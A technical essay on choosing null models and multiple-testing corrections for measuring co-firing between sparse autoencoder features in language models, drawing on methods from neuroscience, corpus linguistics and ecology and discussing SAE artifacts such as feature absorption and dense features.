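Shuffling within groups of tokens at the same position accounts for features tied to a place in the text. If two features fire only on the first token of 1,024-token texts, each in a random half of the texts, their lift is 1,024 over all tokens but 1 among first tokens. Grouping by token identity does the same for features tied to a word. Two features that each fire on a random half of the occurrences of "bank" will have a very high lift over all tokens, and shuffling within those occurrences tests whether they also fire on the same ones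 more often than chance predicts.

Shuffling firings within finer groups lets the test detect fewer associations. If the groups are words, shuffling can't change a feature that fires on every occurrence of one word and nowhere else, so its co-firings always match the expected count. If the groups combine document and word, many will contain a single token, so shuffling within them changes nothing.

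Neuroscientists apply a version of this shuffle, called jitter, to spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons produce. In *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011) simulated two neurons whose firing rates rose and fell together but whose spikes were otherwise independent. Over 100 one-second trials, the neurons spiked within a millisecond of each other 575 times, compared with the roughly 500 that constant rates would have given.

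A test rejects independence when one neuron's record is paired with the other's from a different trial. The rejection is correct because the neurons share a changing rate, but it isn't evidence that one neuron's spikes are timed to the other's. Interval jitter tests for precise timing by moving each spike to a random point within its own 20-millisecond window, which preserves the slower changes in rate. As with the code pair, shared changes in rate and a more precise association are separate questions.

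The right jitter window depends on which coincidences are being tested. According to *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony*, jitter works only if shared changes in rate are slow compared with those coincidences. For features, a window of a few dozen tokens would preserve most of the effect of a paragraph's topic on firing rates while breaking up co-firing on particular tokens.

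### Shifting a feature's firings

Shuffling within a document still breaks up bursts. A circular shift preserves them by moving all of one feature's firings forward by the same random number of tokens. Firings that run past the end reappear at the start. The gaps between firings stay the same, except where the sequence wraps around.

If we shift firings by thousands of tokens through a whole corpus, they land in unrelated documents, so the code pair keeps its lift of 10. The lift falls to 1 if we instead shift them within each document, which keeps the topic the same.

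Harris found, however, that circular shifts produced far more false positives than linear shifts, which don't wrap around. Joining the end of a sequence to its beginning creates a jump that real data lack, so the shifted copies match the other sequence less well than they should. Text has an additional problem because the last tokens of a document differ systematically from the first.

A linear shift test compares the middle section of one sequence with equally long sections of the other, at every offset from −19 to +19 steps. If the association is stronger at zero offset than at all 38 others, the test rejects independence at the 5% level. On the yes/no sequences, Harris reports 10 false positives in 1,000 simulations and 869 detections in 1,000 simulations with a real association. The 5% guarantee requires one of the sequences to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't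 depend on absolute position. Features in text are probably not stationary near the start of a document. Because the test is for a peak at exact alignment, it can also miss features that fire near each other but on different tokens.

Liu (2026), in *Spike-to-Field Mechanisms of Turbulence-Like Dynamics in Spatial Spiking Neural Networks*, shows how much the choice of null model matters. Liu simulated a grid of 576 spiking neurons and counted vortices (points around which the phase of the activity rotates) and tracks (vortices followed over time). Three randomizations preserved the total number of spikes.

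| | What it keeps | Vortices per frame | Long tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original simulation* | | 6.05 | 82.5 |
| Shuffle across cells | Number of spikes in each frame | 0.69 | 8.92 |
| Circular time shifts | Each cell's spike count and position | 1.80 | 29.25 |
| Rearranging the cells | Every spike train and all synchrony | 5.72 | 84.0 |

The original has almost nine times as many vortices as the first null and just over three times as many as the second, but only 6% more than the third. The first two comparisons show that firing rates alone don't produce the vortices, while the third shows that a high vortex count doesn't require the cells to be in their real places. Liu therefore also looked at how activity varied with distance, and this relationship did change when the cells were rearranged.

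### Swapping and resampling documents

Another null pairs feature i's record in one document with feature j's record in a different document of the same length. This preserves everything about each feature on its own, including bursts and the effects of position, and breaks only the link between the two. Harris calls the equivalent method for recordings session permutation, and it gave the correct false-positive rate in every scenario. The method needs at least five sessions to reach significance, which is no obstacle with text. But association due to a shared topic still counts as real under this null, so the code pair keeps its lift of 10.

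The null models compare as follows, assuming that each document is either all code or has none.

| Null model | What it keeps for each feature | What it breaks | Lift of the code pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle | Total firings | Topic, position, words, bursts | 10 |
| Shuffle within domain | Firings per domain | Narrower topics, bursts | 1 |
| Shuffle within document | Firings per document | Position, words, bursts | 1 |
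| Shuffle within position | Firings at each position | Topic, words, bursts | 10, if code is equally common at every position |
| Shuffle within token identity | Firings on each word | Topic, except through word choice | Between 1 and 10 |
| Long circular shift | Total firings, bursts | Topic, position, words | 10 |
| Circular shift within document | Firings per document, bursts | Position, words | 1 |
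| Document swap | Whole pattern in each document | Shared topics, exact alignment | 10 |

A document bootstrap measures how precisely the lift has been estimated. It is not a null model, because it preserves the association between the features. The researcher randomly draws as many documents as the corpus contains, with replacement, recalculates the lift, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give a range for the lift.

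The bursty pair co-fired ten times, all in one document. That document is missing from 37% of the document resamples, so the range starts at zero. Resampling individual tokens would lose all ten co-firings only about once in 22,000 resamples, which would make the association look secure. For the code pair, the document bootstrap would give a range around 10, but it can't show whether topic is the reason.

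Even this can fail when documents share text. If 200 files carry the same license notice, two features that fire on one of its tokens will co-fire in all 200 files, but those co-firings should count as one observation. Removing duplicates first, or resampling all copies of a passage together, avoids the problem.

### What the counting unit changes

A larger counting unit makes co-firing more common and less informative. For two independent features that each fire on 0.25% of tokens, scattered at random, the figures are:

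| Tokens per unit | Units where one given feature fires | Units where both fire | Largest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 400 |
| 32 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 13 |
| 256 | 47% | 22% | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 92% | 85% | 1.1 |

Co-firing in the same block is also a different claim from co-firing on the same token. If code comes in whole blocks of 256 tokens, both code features fire in practically every code block and in no other. Their phi is 0.09 by token and 1 by block, and the block-level value would still be 1 if they never fired on the same token.

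Blocks can nevertheless be the better unit for broad concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions instead of on adjacent tokens, so two features for the same subject may rarely fire on the same token. Another option is to train the SAE on blocks, as *Beyond Token Scale* does by averaging the model's activations over a chunk of text before encoding them. In one such SAE, 34.8% of sampled features represented a stable concept that surface wording couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% in a token-level SAE. However, the block-level SAE learns different features, so their co-firing provides little evidence about pairs in the token-level dictionary.

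The order of randomizing and binning matters as well. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (Stella, Bouss et al., 2022) tested six randomization methods on simulated spikes with no real patterns. The most widely used method, which moves each spike independently by up to 25 milliseconds, gave 522 and 302 false patterns on two kinds of data, while most of the others gave about 14 and 9. Moving the spikes often put two of them in the same 5-millisecond bin, where they counted as one. The randomized data therefore lost up to 10% of a neuron's spikes, which made the expected number of patterns too low.

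For bursty features, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose two features each fire on 2,500 of a million tokens, in 250 bursts of ten. Each appears in about 6% of 256-token blocks, so they would share about 0.4% of blocks by chance. Shuffling the tokens before forming blocks scatters the bursts and raises the expected share to 22%. A pair that shared 2% of blocks, five times the chance level, would then appear to fire together less often than chance. Forming the blocks first and then shuffling whole blocks avoids this. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* uses the same order for neural recordings and warns that accidentally changing the spike counts can produce erroneous results.

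### Topic groups in Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE gives every feature a learned coefficient for how slowly its signal fades. For each pair of features, they count how often one fires within 16 tokens of the other, instead of counting only when both fire on the same token. They divide this count by the count expected by chance, then average over both directions to get the co-activation ratio. A feature's partners are the eight features with which it has the highest ratios.

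Luo and colleagues found the partners in 2,048 documents and tested them on new ones, which guards against pairs that coincided in a few documents by luck. In the new documents, three groups, about sports, clinical studies and family, had high ratios within each group and low ratios between groups. The researchers chose these groups as illustrations, so the results are weak evidence of how typical such groups are.

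A second test covers many more features. Luo and colleagues took 256-token segments of exam questions in four subjects and followed each segment with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature that fired in the first segment, they compared its partners' activity in the two continuations. They did the same for random features matched to the partners on firing frequency and persistence.

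The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The matched random features showed no such difference. Using new documents for both continuations rules out continuity of the text as an explanation, and the matching rules out frequency and persistence. This is good evidence that partners share a topic.

The comparison with random features is not evidence of a link beyond topic, because most random features belong to other topics. Testing for such a link would require random features that also match the partners' firing rates within each subject. Another experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that any link beyond topic may be weak. Using a standard SAE, they let each feature's past activity help reconstruct the model's later activations through eight other features. Partner features did only slightly better than random features,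 and worse than the features with the most similar directions.

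## From a score to a decision when there are millions of pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and listing the associated ones requires a cutoff. If every feature fired on 20 tokens in a million, independently of the others, each pair would have about a 7 in 100 million chance of sharing at least two tokens, the same as pair B. About ten of the 134 million pairs would still share that many, each with a lift of 5,000.

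For dense features, the problem is instead that a statistically significant association may be meaningless. If two features each fire on 20% of tokens and have a lift of 1.1, their co-firing count in a million tokens is 25 standard deviations above the count expected under independence. That excess is too large to be chance, however many pairs were tested, but it could still come from differences in L0, which alone can give every pair in a dictionary a lift of 1.36.

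The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 134 million pairs, a level of 5% becomes about 4 in 10 billion, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole dictionary to at most 5%. The rare features must now share three tokens instead of two to pass. The correction removes coincidences but not trivial associations, since the dense features still pass with a lift of only 1.025, or 1.0008 in a sample of a billion tokens.

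### Kilgarriff's objection and the replies

Linguists ran into the second problem as their corpora grew. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that people don't choose words at random, so a null hypothesis of independence is never true of language, and any test will reject it given enough data. In one of the paper's examples, supermarket sales of cat food and shoe polish have no obvious connection, but they are associated if both depend even slightly on the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income. A thousand shopping trips would be enough to detect the link between strawberries and cream, and a billion would probably be enough for cat food and shoe polish.

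More frequent words have the same effect as a larger sample. The British National Corpus contains "the" six million times and "cat food" 66 times, so almost anything will test as associated with "the". A lift of 1.1 passes the Bonferroni cutoff with about 61,000 tokens when each feature fires on 20% of them, but it takes about 600 million tokens when each fires on one in 400.

Kilgarriff also divided 820 long texts at random into two corpora and used a chi-squared test to compare each word's frequency in the two. If the words had been divided at random one by one, the average error term in the test would have been 0.5. For the ten most common words, it was 18.8.

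In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) divided a collection of British fiction at random 500 times, which made the hypothesis of no difference true by definition. A sound test should then give p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true) spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of words and the log-likelihood ratio test for 65%, because both treat every word as an independent observation. Two tests that treat each text as one observation failed for only 3.6%.

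The name "Matilda", for example, occurs 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women, and the chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But only five of the 409 books contain the name, and one book accounts for all 408 uses by men. The tests based on whole texts give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

Document-level resampling fixes the same problem for features, but it doesn't address the point about cat food. Two features' true lift is almost never exactly 1, even within one topic, because both depend a little on formality, sentence length or something else that the null model leaves out. A better null model removes the largest trivial associations, but with enough tokens the test will still detect the smaller ones.

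Another reply, which Gries made in 2005 according to Lijffijt and colleagues, is to look at effect sizes and confidence intervals. In the mailing-list discussion *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) still maintains that p-values corrected for multiple testing sometimes work exactly as they should, and warns that effect sizes can also be inflated when the data points depend on each other.

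For features, this means checking whether the lower end of the range for a pair's lift is above some value that matters, such as 2. The dense pair with a lift of 1.1 then fails however large the sample is. The range also has to account for the number of pairs searched. If two features each fire on 20 tokens in a million and fire together on two of them, the usual 95% range for their lift is about 600 to 18,000, which passes easily. After adjusting for 134 million pairs, the range starts below 1, so the pair fails.

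Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, accepts Kilgarriff's point about sample size but rejects his reason for it. A test assumes that the sample was drawn at random from a population, not that writers choose their words at random. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, also attributes the randomness to how the corpus is selected. Koplenig argues that corpora aren't random samples of a language, so linguists should abandon significance tests. Interpretability researchers are better placed, at least when a model's training data are public, because they can sample documents from the data at random. Their conclusions then apply to that collection, which is often the one they care about.

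### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni's correction guards against a single false positive, but someone who wants a list of several thousand pairs can usually tolerate a few wrong ones. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted pairs that are false, averaged over repeated samples. The standard way to keep it below a chosen level q, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, is as follows:

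1. Sort the p-values of all r pairs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k / r.
3. Accept the first k pairs.

The cutoff adapts to the data. At q = 5%, two shared tokens are enough evidence to accept a pair of the rare features once about 200 pairs in the dictionary have evidence at least that strong, because chance alone would produce only about ten such pairs.

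The limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list, so one part of the list can far exceed it. Suppose 1,500 common features are all associated with one another, if only because L0 varies, while the other 14,884 features each fire 20 times in a million tokens and are independent of everything. The common features form 1.1 million pairs, all of which pass. That raises the cutoff to just over 0.0004, so a pair of rare features passes if they share a single token. About 44,000 rare pairs join the list by coincidence, and the overall false discovery rate is still under 5%. Sorting the list by lift would put all 44,000 at the top. Controlling the false discovery rate separately for pairs with similar firing rates avoids this.

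The pairs also overlap, since each feature in this dictionary belongs to 16,383 of them. Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, and tests on overlapping pairs may not meet either condition. If a feature fires mainly in one unusual document, thousands of its pairs can look associated at the same time. False discoveries therefore come in clusters, and the share of discoveries that are false may average 5% but be near zero in most samples and very high in a few. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version holds under any dependence, but it divides the cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r, which is about 19 for 134 million pairs.

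Gotelli and Ulrich (2009), in *The empirical Bayes approach as a tool to identify non-random species associations*, tested how one real association affects other pairs. They added two species that always occurred together to random tables averaging 55 species. On average, between 3 and 22 further pairs then became significant, depending on the table, each linking one of the new species to an original one. About four would be expected anyway, because two extra species create about 110 new pairs. Part of the reason for the excess is that when an original species overlaps by chance with one of the two new species, it overlaps just as much with the other. Near-duplicate features in a dictionary would duplicate chance associations in the same way.

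### Using randomized copies to count false positives

Randomization is too slow to measure a tiny p-value for each of 134 million pairs, but a thousand copies are plenty for estimating how many pairs in total would pass a given cutoff by chance. Gotelli and Ulrich build a screen on this idea, adapting a method from genetics called empirical Bayes. It uses the C-score, rescaled to run from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap):

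1. Calculate the score of every pair and sort the pairs into bins by score.
2. Randomize the table 1,000 times, keeping the row and column totals, and find the average number of pairs in each bin.
3. Where a bin has more real pairs than that average, keep only the excess, choosing the most extreme pairs.
4. Of these, keep only the pairs that are also significant individually.

A stricter version replaces the average in step 3 with the upper end of the range found in the copies. In data on 71 beetle species on 17 islands, one bin had 32 pairs. The copies averaged 19.5 pairs in that bin, with an upper limit of 26, so the strict version kept six of the 32. Of all 2,485 pairs, 42 were individually significant, 15 remained significant after Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, six passed the screen and one passed its strict version.

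The strict version found the planted pair that always occurred together in 0–56% of the tables, depending on the type of table, while Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction found it in 31–83%. The bins would also need to change for features, because most sparse features hardly ever co-fire and nearly all their pairs would land in the bin closest to 1. Sorting pairs by firing rate and p-value would work better.

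A table can be clearly non-random as a whole even when no individual pair can be identified as associated. The Vanuatu bird data contain 1,540 pairs of species, and their average C-score is more than four standard deviations above the fixed-fixed null. But only 48 pairs are significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 77 expected by chance, and none remains significant after Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction. A dictionary could likewise contain many weak associations that are clear in the average but can't be identified pair by pair.

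Microbial ecologists already count false positives by repeating their analyses on randomized data. *Keystone Species and Modularity in Microbial Hydrocarbon Degradation Uncovered by Network Analysis* applies Fisher's exact test to every pair, follows it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and repeats the test on 100 tables randomized with row and column totals fixed. *Environmental vulnerability of the global ocean epipelagic plankton community interactome* reruns its network analysis on randomized data and reports a false discovery rate of at most 3.6%. That estimate counts only links found in both the real and randomized networks. It may be too low, because chance tends to link different pairs each time. The total number of links in a randomized network is a safer basis for the estimate.

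### Permuting the maximum

Randomized copies of the data can also control the chance of even one false positive. The researcher records the highest score in each copy, over all features or pairs, and accepts a score from the real data only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. The method needs no formula for the dependence between scores, because that dependence is much the same in each copy as in the real data.

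In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a permutation test to look for features behind the small language model Qwen3-1.7B's habit of falling back on philosophical vocabulary when asked open-ended questions about itself. They compared 1,633 answers that used this vocabulary with 1,994 answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. For each of about 32,000 features, they calculated the difference in average activation between the two groups. The largest difference was 31.55. They then reassigned the answers to groups at random 200 times and found the largest difference each time. These 200 maxima averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, which gives a p-value below 0.005.

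Shuffling whole answers prevented repetition within an answer from inflating the result. But the answers came from only 20 introspective and 20 practical questions, with up to 100 answers to each. Shuffling questions instead would have been a stricter test of whether the difference holds for new questions. It would probably also have produced larger maxima, because a question about soup activates soup features in all its answers.

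The choice of score matters a great deal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the raw difference because standardizing it made the score larger for random groups than for real ones. Standardizing divides by the spread across features, which is mostly noise when the groups are random. Lift would be a worse choice for pairs. In a dictionary with 10,000 independent features that each fire 20 times in a million tokens, 97% of the copies would contain a pair with a lift of at least 5,000, so pair C's lift of 20 could not count as significant. Using the smallest exact p-value in each copy puts common and rare pairs on the same scale.

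### Knockoffs test something else

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate for SAE features with model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic version of a feature, built to have the same correlations with the other features but no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. Enkhbayar used the 512 most active of 32,768 features in the small model Pythia-70M, along with their knockoffs, to predict whether 4,096 movie-review sentences were positive or negative. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the prediction minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

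A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

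This tests whether each feature helps predict sentiment once the other features are taken into account, not whether any two features co-fire. One could adapt it by treating each feature's firing as the outcome in turn, but that would test whether two features are still associated after accounting for all the others in the dictionary. Two features that fire together because of a shared parent could fail such a test, even though their co-firing is real.

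The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar builds them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar says the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious, but a feature's failure to pass is weak evidence of this, especially if it overlaps with another useful feature.

### The MetaSAEs result

Levinson's MetaSAEs study tests all the pairs in a dictionary together. Its method aims to stop SAE features from blending several concepts. It trains a small second SAE to rebuild the main SAE's feature directions from a shared set of 1,800, and penalizes the main SAE whenever its directions are easy to rebuild. Levinson trained such a "joint" SAE and an ordinary "solo" one on the same layer of GPT-2 large, each with 20,480 features and an average L0 of 64, and counted co-firing on 35 million new tokens. The mean absolute phi was 0.00227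 for the solo SAE and 7.5% lower for the joint one. A t-test over about 209 million pairs gave t = −53.1.

That t-value treats the pairs as independent, but they come from only 20,480 features, each of which appears in 20,479 pairs. Even a correct test over pairs would only show that these two dictionaries differ. To attribute the difference to the penalty, we would also need to know how much dictionaries vary from one training run to the next.

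Levinson did check this, and four more solo SAEs averaged 0.00215 ± 0.00001. The joint SAE, at about 0.00210, is only 2% below that. Most of the 7.5% difference arose because the original solo SAE was unusually high. The joint SAE also used the best of nine penalty settings, chosen partly for its low phi. The other eight settings gave results from 4.4% below the original solo SAE to 3.8% above it, and all three with the strongest penalty were above it.

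It's also unclear what the mean absolute phi measures. The average firing rate is 64/20,480, or one token in 320. At that rate, two features that never co-fire would have a phi of about −0.003, which is already larger in absolute value than the reported mean. Most features are rarer than average, so their minimum phi is closer to zero, but about 76% of the pairs had a negative phi. Levinson reports that the mean signed phi is only slightly positive. The negative pairs must therefore contribute almost as much to the mean absolute phi as the positive ones, so nearly half of that mean may come from features that don't fire together.

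Uneven firing rates can also lower the mean absolute phi. If half the features fired at 1.5 times the average rate and half at 0.5 times, the mean absolute phi of pairs that never co-fire would be about 7% lower than if all features fired equally often. Levinson's argument that changes in firing rates can't affect phi is therefore wrong.

The rest of Levinson's case is stronger. The two SAEs had similar distributions of firing rates, and the joint one had no dead features. The fall in phi came from the positive pairs, while the negative pairs hardly changed, as one would expect if the features blended less. Training with the second SAE but without the penalty had no consistent effect.

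Levinson also used a measure that doesn't involve co-firing. A language model used a description of each feature to classify examples of its activity as real or altered. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with 0 equivalent to guessing. The average was 0.248 for the joint SAE and 0.230 for the solo one. This is useful independent evidence of a small improvement, although the joint feature scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs.

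Levinson gives examples of solo features that the joint SAE split by meaning. One solo feature fires on both senses of "too", and Levinson describes two joint features as taking one sense each ("too hot" and "me too"). Their phi values with the solo feature are 0.710 and 0.799. The squares of these values add up to 1.14, and they could not exceed 1 in total if the two joint features never fired together. The phi between the two joint features must be at least 0.14. The same calculation for "cookies", an example from the larger model Gemma 2 9B, gives at least 0.32 between a feature for baking and one for web browsers. These splits are less clean than described. The figures for three features that divide up the word "let" are consistent with a clean split.

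## How the sparse autoencoder itself creates and hides co-firing

Levinson trained two kinds of SAE on the same layer of the same model, and their features co-fired to different degrees. Co-firing counts therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the model and the text. Shuffling the activation matrix can't separate these influences, because the SAE produced the matrix. In this section, a concept is something the model represents, and a feature is the SAE unit meant to capture it.

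### Absorption

SAE training rewards using few features at a time. When one concept implies another, as "the word *short*" implies "starts with S", an SAE with one feature for each concept has to fire both on "short". It can fire just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and silencing the "starts with S" feature on that word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption.

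The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy model with four concepts, represented by mutually perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Concept A occurred in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then let concept B occur only when A did, still in 5% of samples. The feature for A stopped firing whenever B was present, and the direction of B's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

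In a million samples, the concepts and their features would have these counts:

| | Concepts A and B | Features for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A occurs or fires | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| B occurs or fires | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both | 50,000 | 0 |
| Expected if independent | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |

Two concepts that are as closely nested as possible now look mutually exclusive.

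Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let a and b be the two concepts' directions, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). B's feature has direction b + δa.

| Sample contains | Value of A's feature | Value of B's feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | a |
| A and B | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the feature values, which the sparsity penalty discourages, falls as δ rises. In the toy model, its average is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Many SAEs fix the length of each direction at 1. B's feature then needs a value of √2 to compensate, but the average still falls to 0.27. The proof compares only solutions of this form. The toy SAE's training was not restricted to them, but it produced the same pattern.

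For any δ below 1, A's feature still fires weakly alongside B's, so the co-firing count depends on the threshold. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of A, A's feature had a value of 1.00 without B. With B present, the value was 0.22 with A at full strength, 0.12 at 90% and zero at 75%. A threshold of zero would count the full-strength and 90% cases as co-firing, while a threshold of 0.5 would count none of the three.

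Correcting for frequency doesn't help. In pair C, where all 500 of the child's firings coincide with the parent's, full absorption would leave no co-firings, compared with about 25 expected under independence. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 100 billion, so the pair would show significant avoidance even after Bonferroni correction. If the child fired on only 20 tokens, the expected count would be 1, and the pair would look unrelated. In both cases the overlap coefficient, otherwise a good score for parent-child pairs, would fall from 1 to 0.

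### The word "short" in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to recognize a word's first letter, then looked for SAE features that also detect first letters. In a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second feature fires on variants of "short". Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first feature's, but the second feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

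Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model still represents and uses "starts with S" for this word, even though the S feature doesn't fire.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. All these tests concern first letters, so they don't show how common absorption is for topics or for behavior such as deception.

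L0 also affects features' errors. At a low L0, first-letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, which hides co-firing. At a high L0, they caught more cases but also fired on the wrong words, which can create co-firing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who found that SAEs with the wrong L0 learn incorrect features.

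### Splitting and merging

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues first described, happens when a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Like the two Arabic features, they share a meaning but should rarely fire on the same token. Splitting is less misleading than absorption because combining the two features recovers the whole concept.

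Feature splitting also changes how features score with other features. If a sparse feature splits at random into ten equal parts, each part has a tenth of the original's observed and expected co-firing counts with any third feature. Lift stays the same, but phi falls by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. A wider dictionary can therefore have a lower average phi even though the model has not changed.

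A dictionary that is too narrow can create co-firing. Suppose concept A occurs on 100,000 of a million tokens. Concepts B and C each occur independently on 10,000 of those 100,000, so they share 1,000 tokens. If the dictionary has no feature for A, training may mix part of A's direction into the features for B and C. Both features can then fire weakly on the 81,000 tokens where A occurs without B or C. A higher threshold would remove most of these false co-firings. Chanin and others call this kind of problem feature hedging, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among known SAE failures.

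### How much co-occurrence recovery allows

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, work out conditions under which a model's activations determine the concepts behind them, apart from their order, scale and any splitting. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions. One of their conditions limits co-occurrence: for every pair of concepts, the share of one concept's occurrences that include the other must be far below

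1 / √n

where n is the number of concepts. This share is the conditional probability used earlier as a score for pairs.

They tested the limit, which is 1/√n for n concepts, in simulations with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, where it is 6.25%. Their training method recovered a sharply lower proportion of the concepts as the largest share approached that value. With 16,384 concepts, the limit would be 0.8%.

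A child concept that never occurs without its parent has a share of 100%, so it breaks the condition no matter how many concepts there are. Unrelated concepts can also break it. A concept that occurs on 10% of tokens will be present for about 10% of every unrelated concept's occurrences, which is more than ten times the limit.

The condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible when the condition is exceeded. The simulations also test only one training method, on artificial data. But like the toy model of absorption, they suggest that the more strongly two concepts co-occur, the less reliably their features reflect it.

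### Dense features

Dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are involved in a large share of all co-firing. In a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense features tied to a first letter, which were 20% of its dense features. That implies about 105 dense features, of which more than ten fire on the average token. If 50 features fire per token (an L0 of 50), more than a third of co-firing pairs would include at least one dense feature.

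Most of the densest features come in antipodal pairs, in which two features have nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. An SAE feature can't take a negative value, so the dictionary needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. The two will rarely fire together. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they never co-fire, their phi is −0.67, which would look like strong avoidance between two concepts even though both features represent the same quantity.

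Some dense features also seem to change meaning between documents. Sun and colleagues describe an antipodal pair that separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When they steered the model toward one side of such a pair, its output usually moved toward what that side had represented in the same text. A casino feature might therefore co-fire with one side of the pair in some documents and with the other side in others, and the two associations could cancel when the documents are pooled.

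Dense features reflect something dense in the model's activations, not just training errors. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features didn't have this effect. But Sun and colleagues warn that the SAE may split this dense part of the activations into different directions from those the model uses, because dense features co-occur so often that many combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well. Co-firing between two dense features may then depend more on which directions the SAE learned than on the model.

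### Replacing the network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The false result arose because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should similarly run their methods on neural networks that can't have learned anything, to see which findings still appear.

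The basic version keeps the network's architecture and replaces its trained weights with random ones. Other versions randomize a single block of the network, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B such networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

In one test, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers pass on a lot of information about the words they receive, so beating chance doesn't show that the trained layers computed anything. Twenty random networks are enough for this kind of comparison to reach p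 = 0.048.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on randomized versions of those models. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE and then used the descriptions to identify where the features fired. The scores on this task were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced every token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

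In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features from the random models mostly remained specific to one or a few.

A random network could produce one feature for "goal" and another for "striker", and both would fire in the same 256-token blocks because the words occur together. Groups of features about sports or code might therefore appear even if the network was never trained. But features for two different words couldn't fire on the same token, so a random network is less likely to reproduce token-level co-firing between abstract features.

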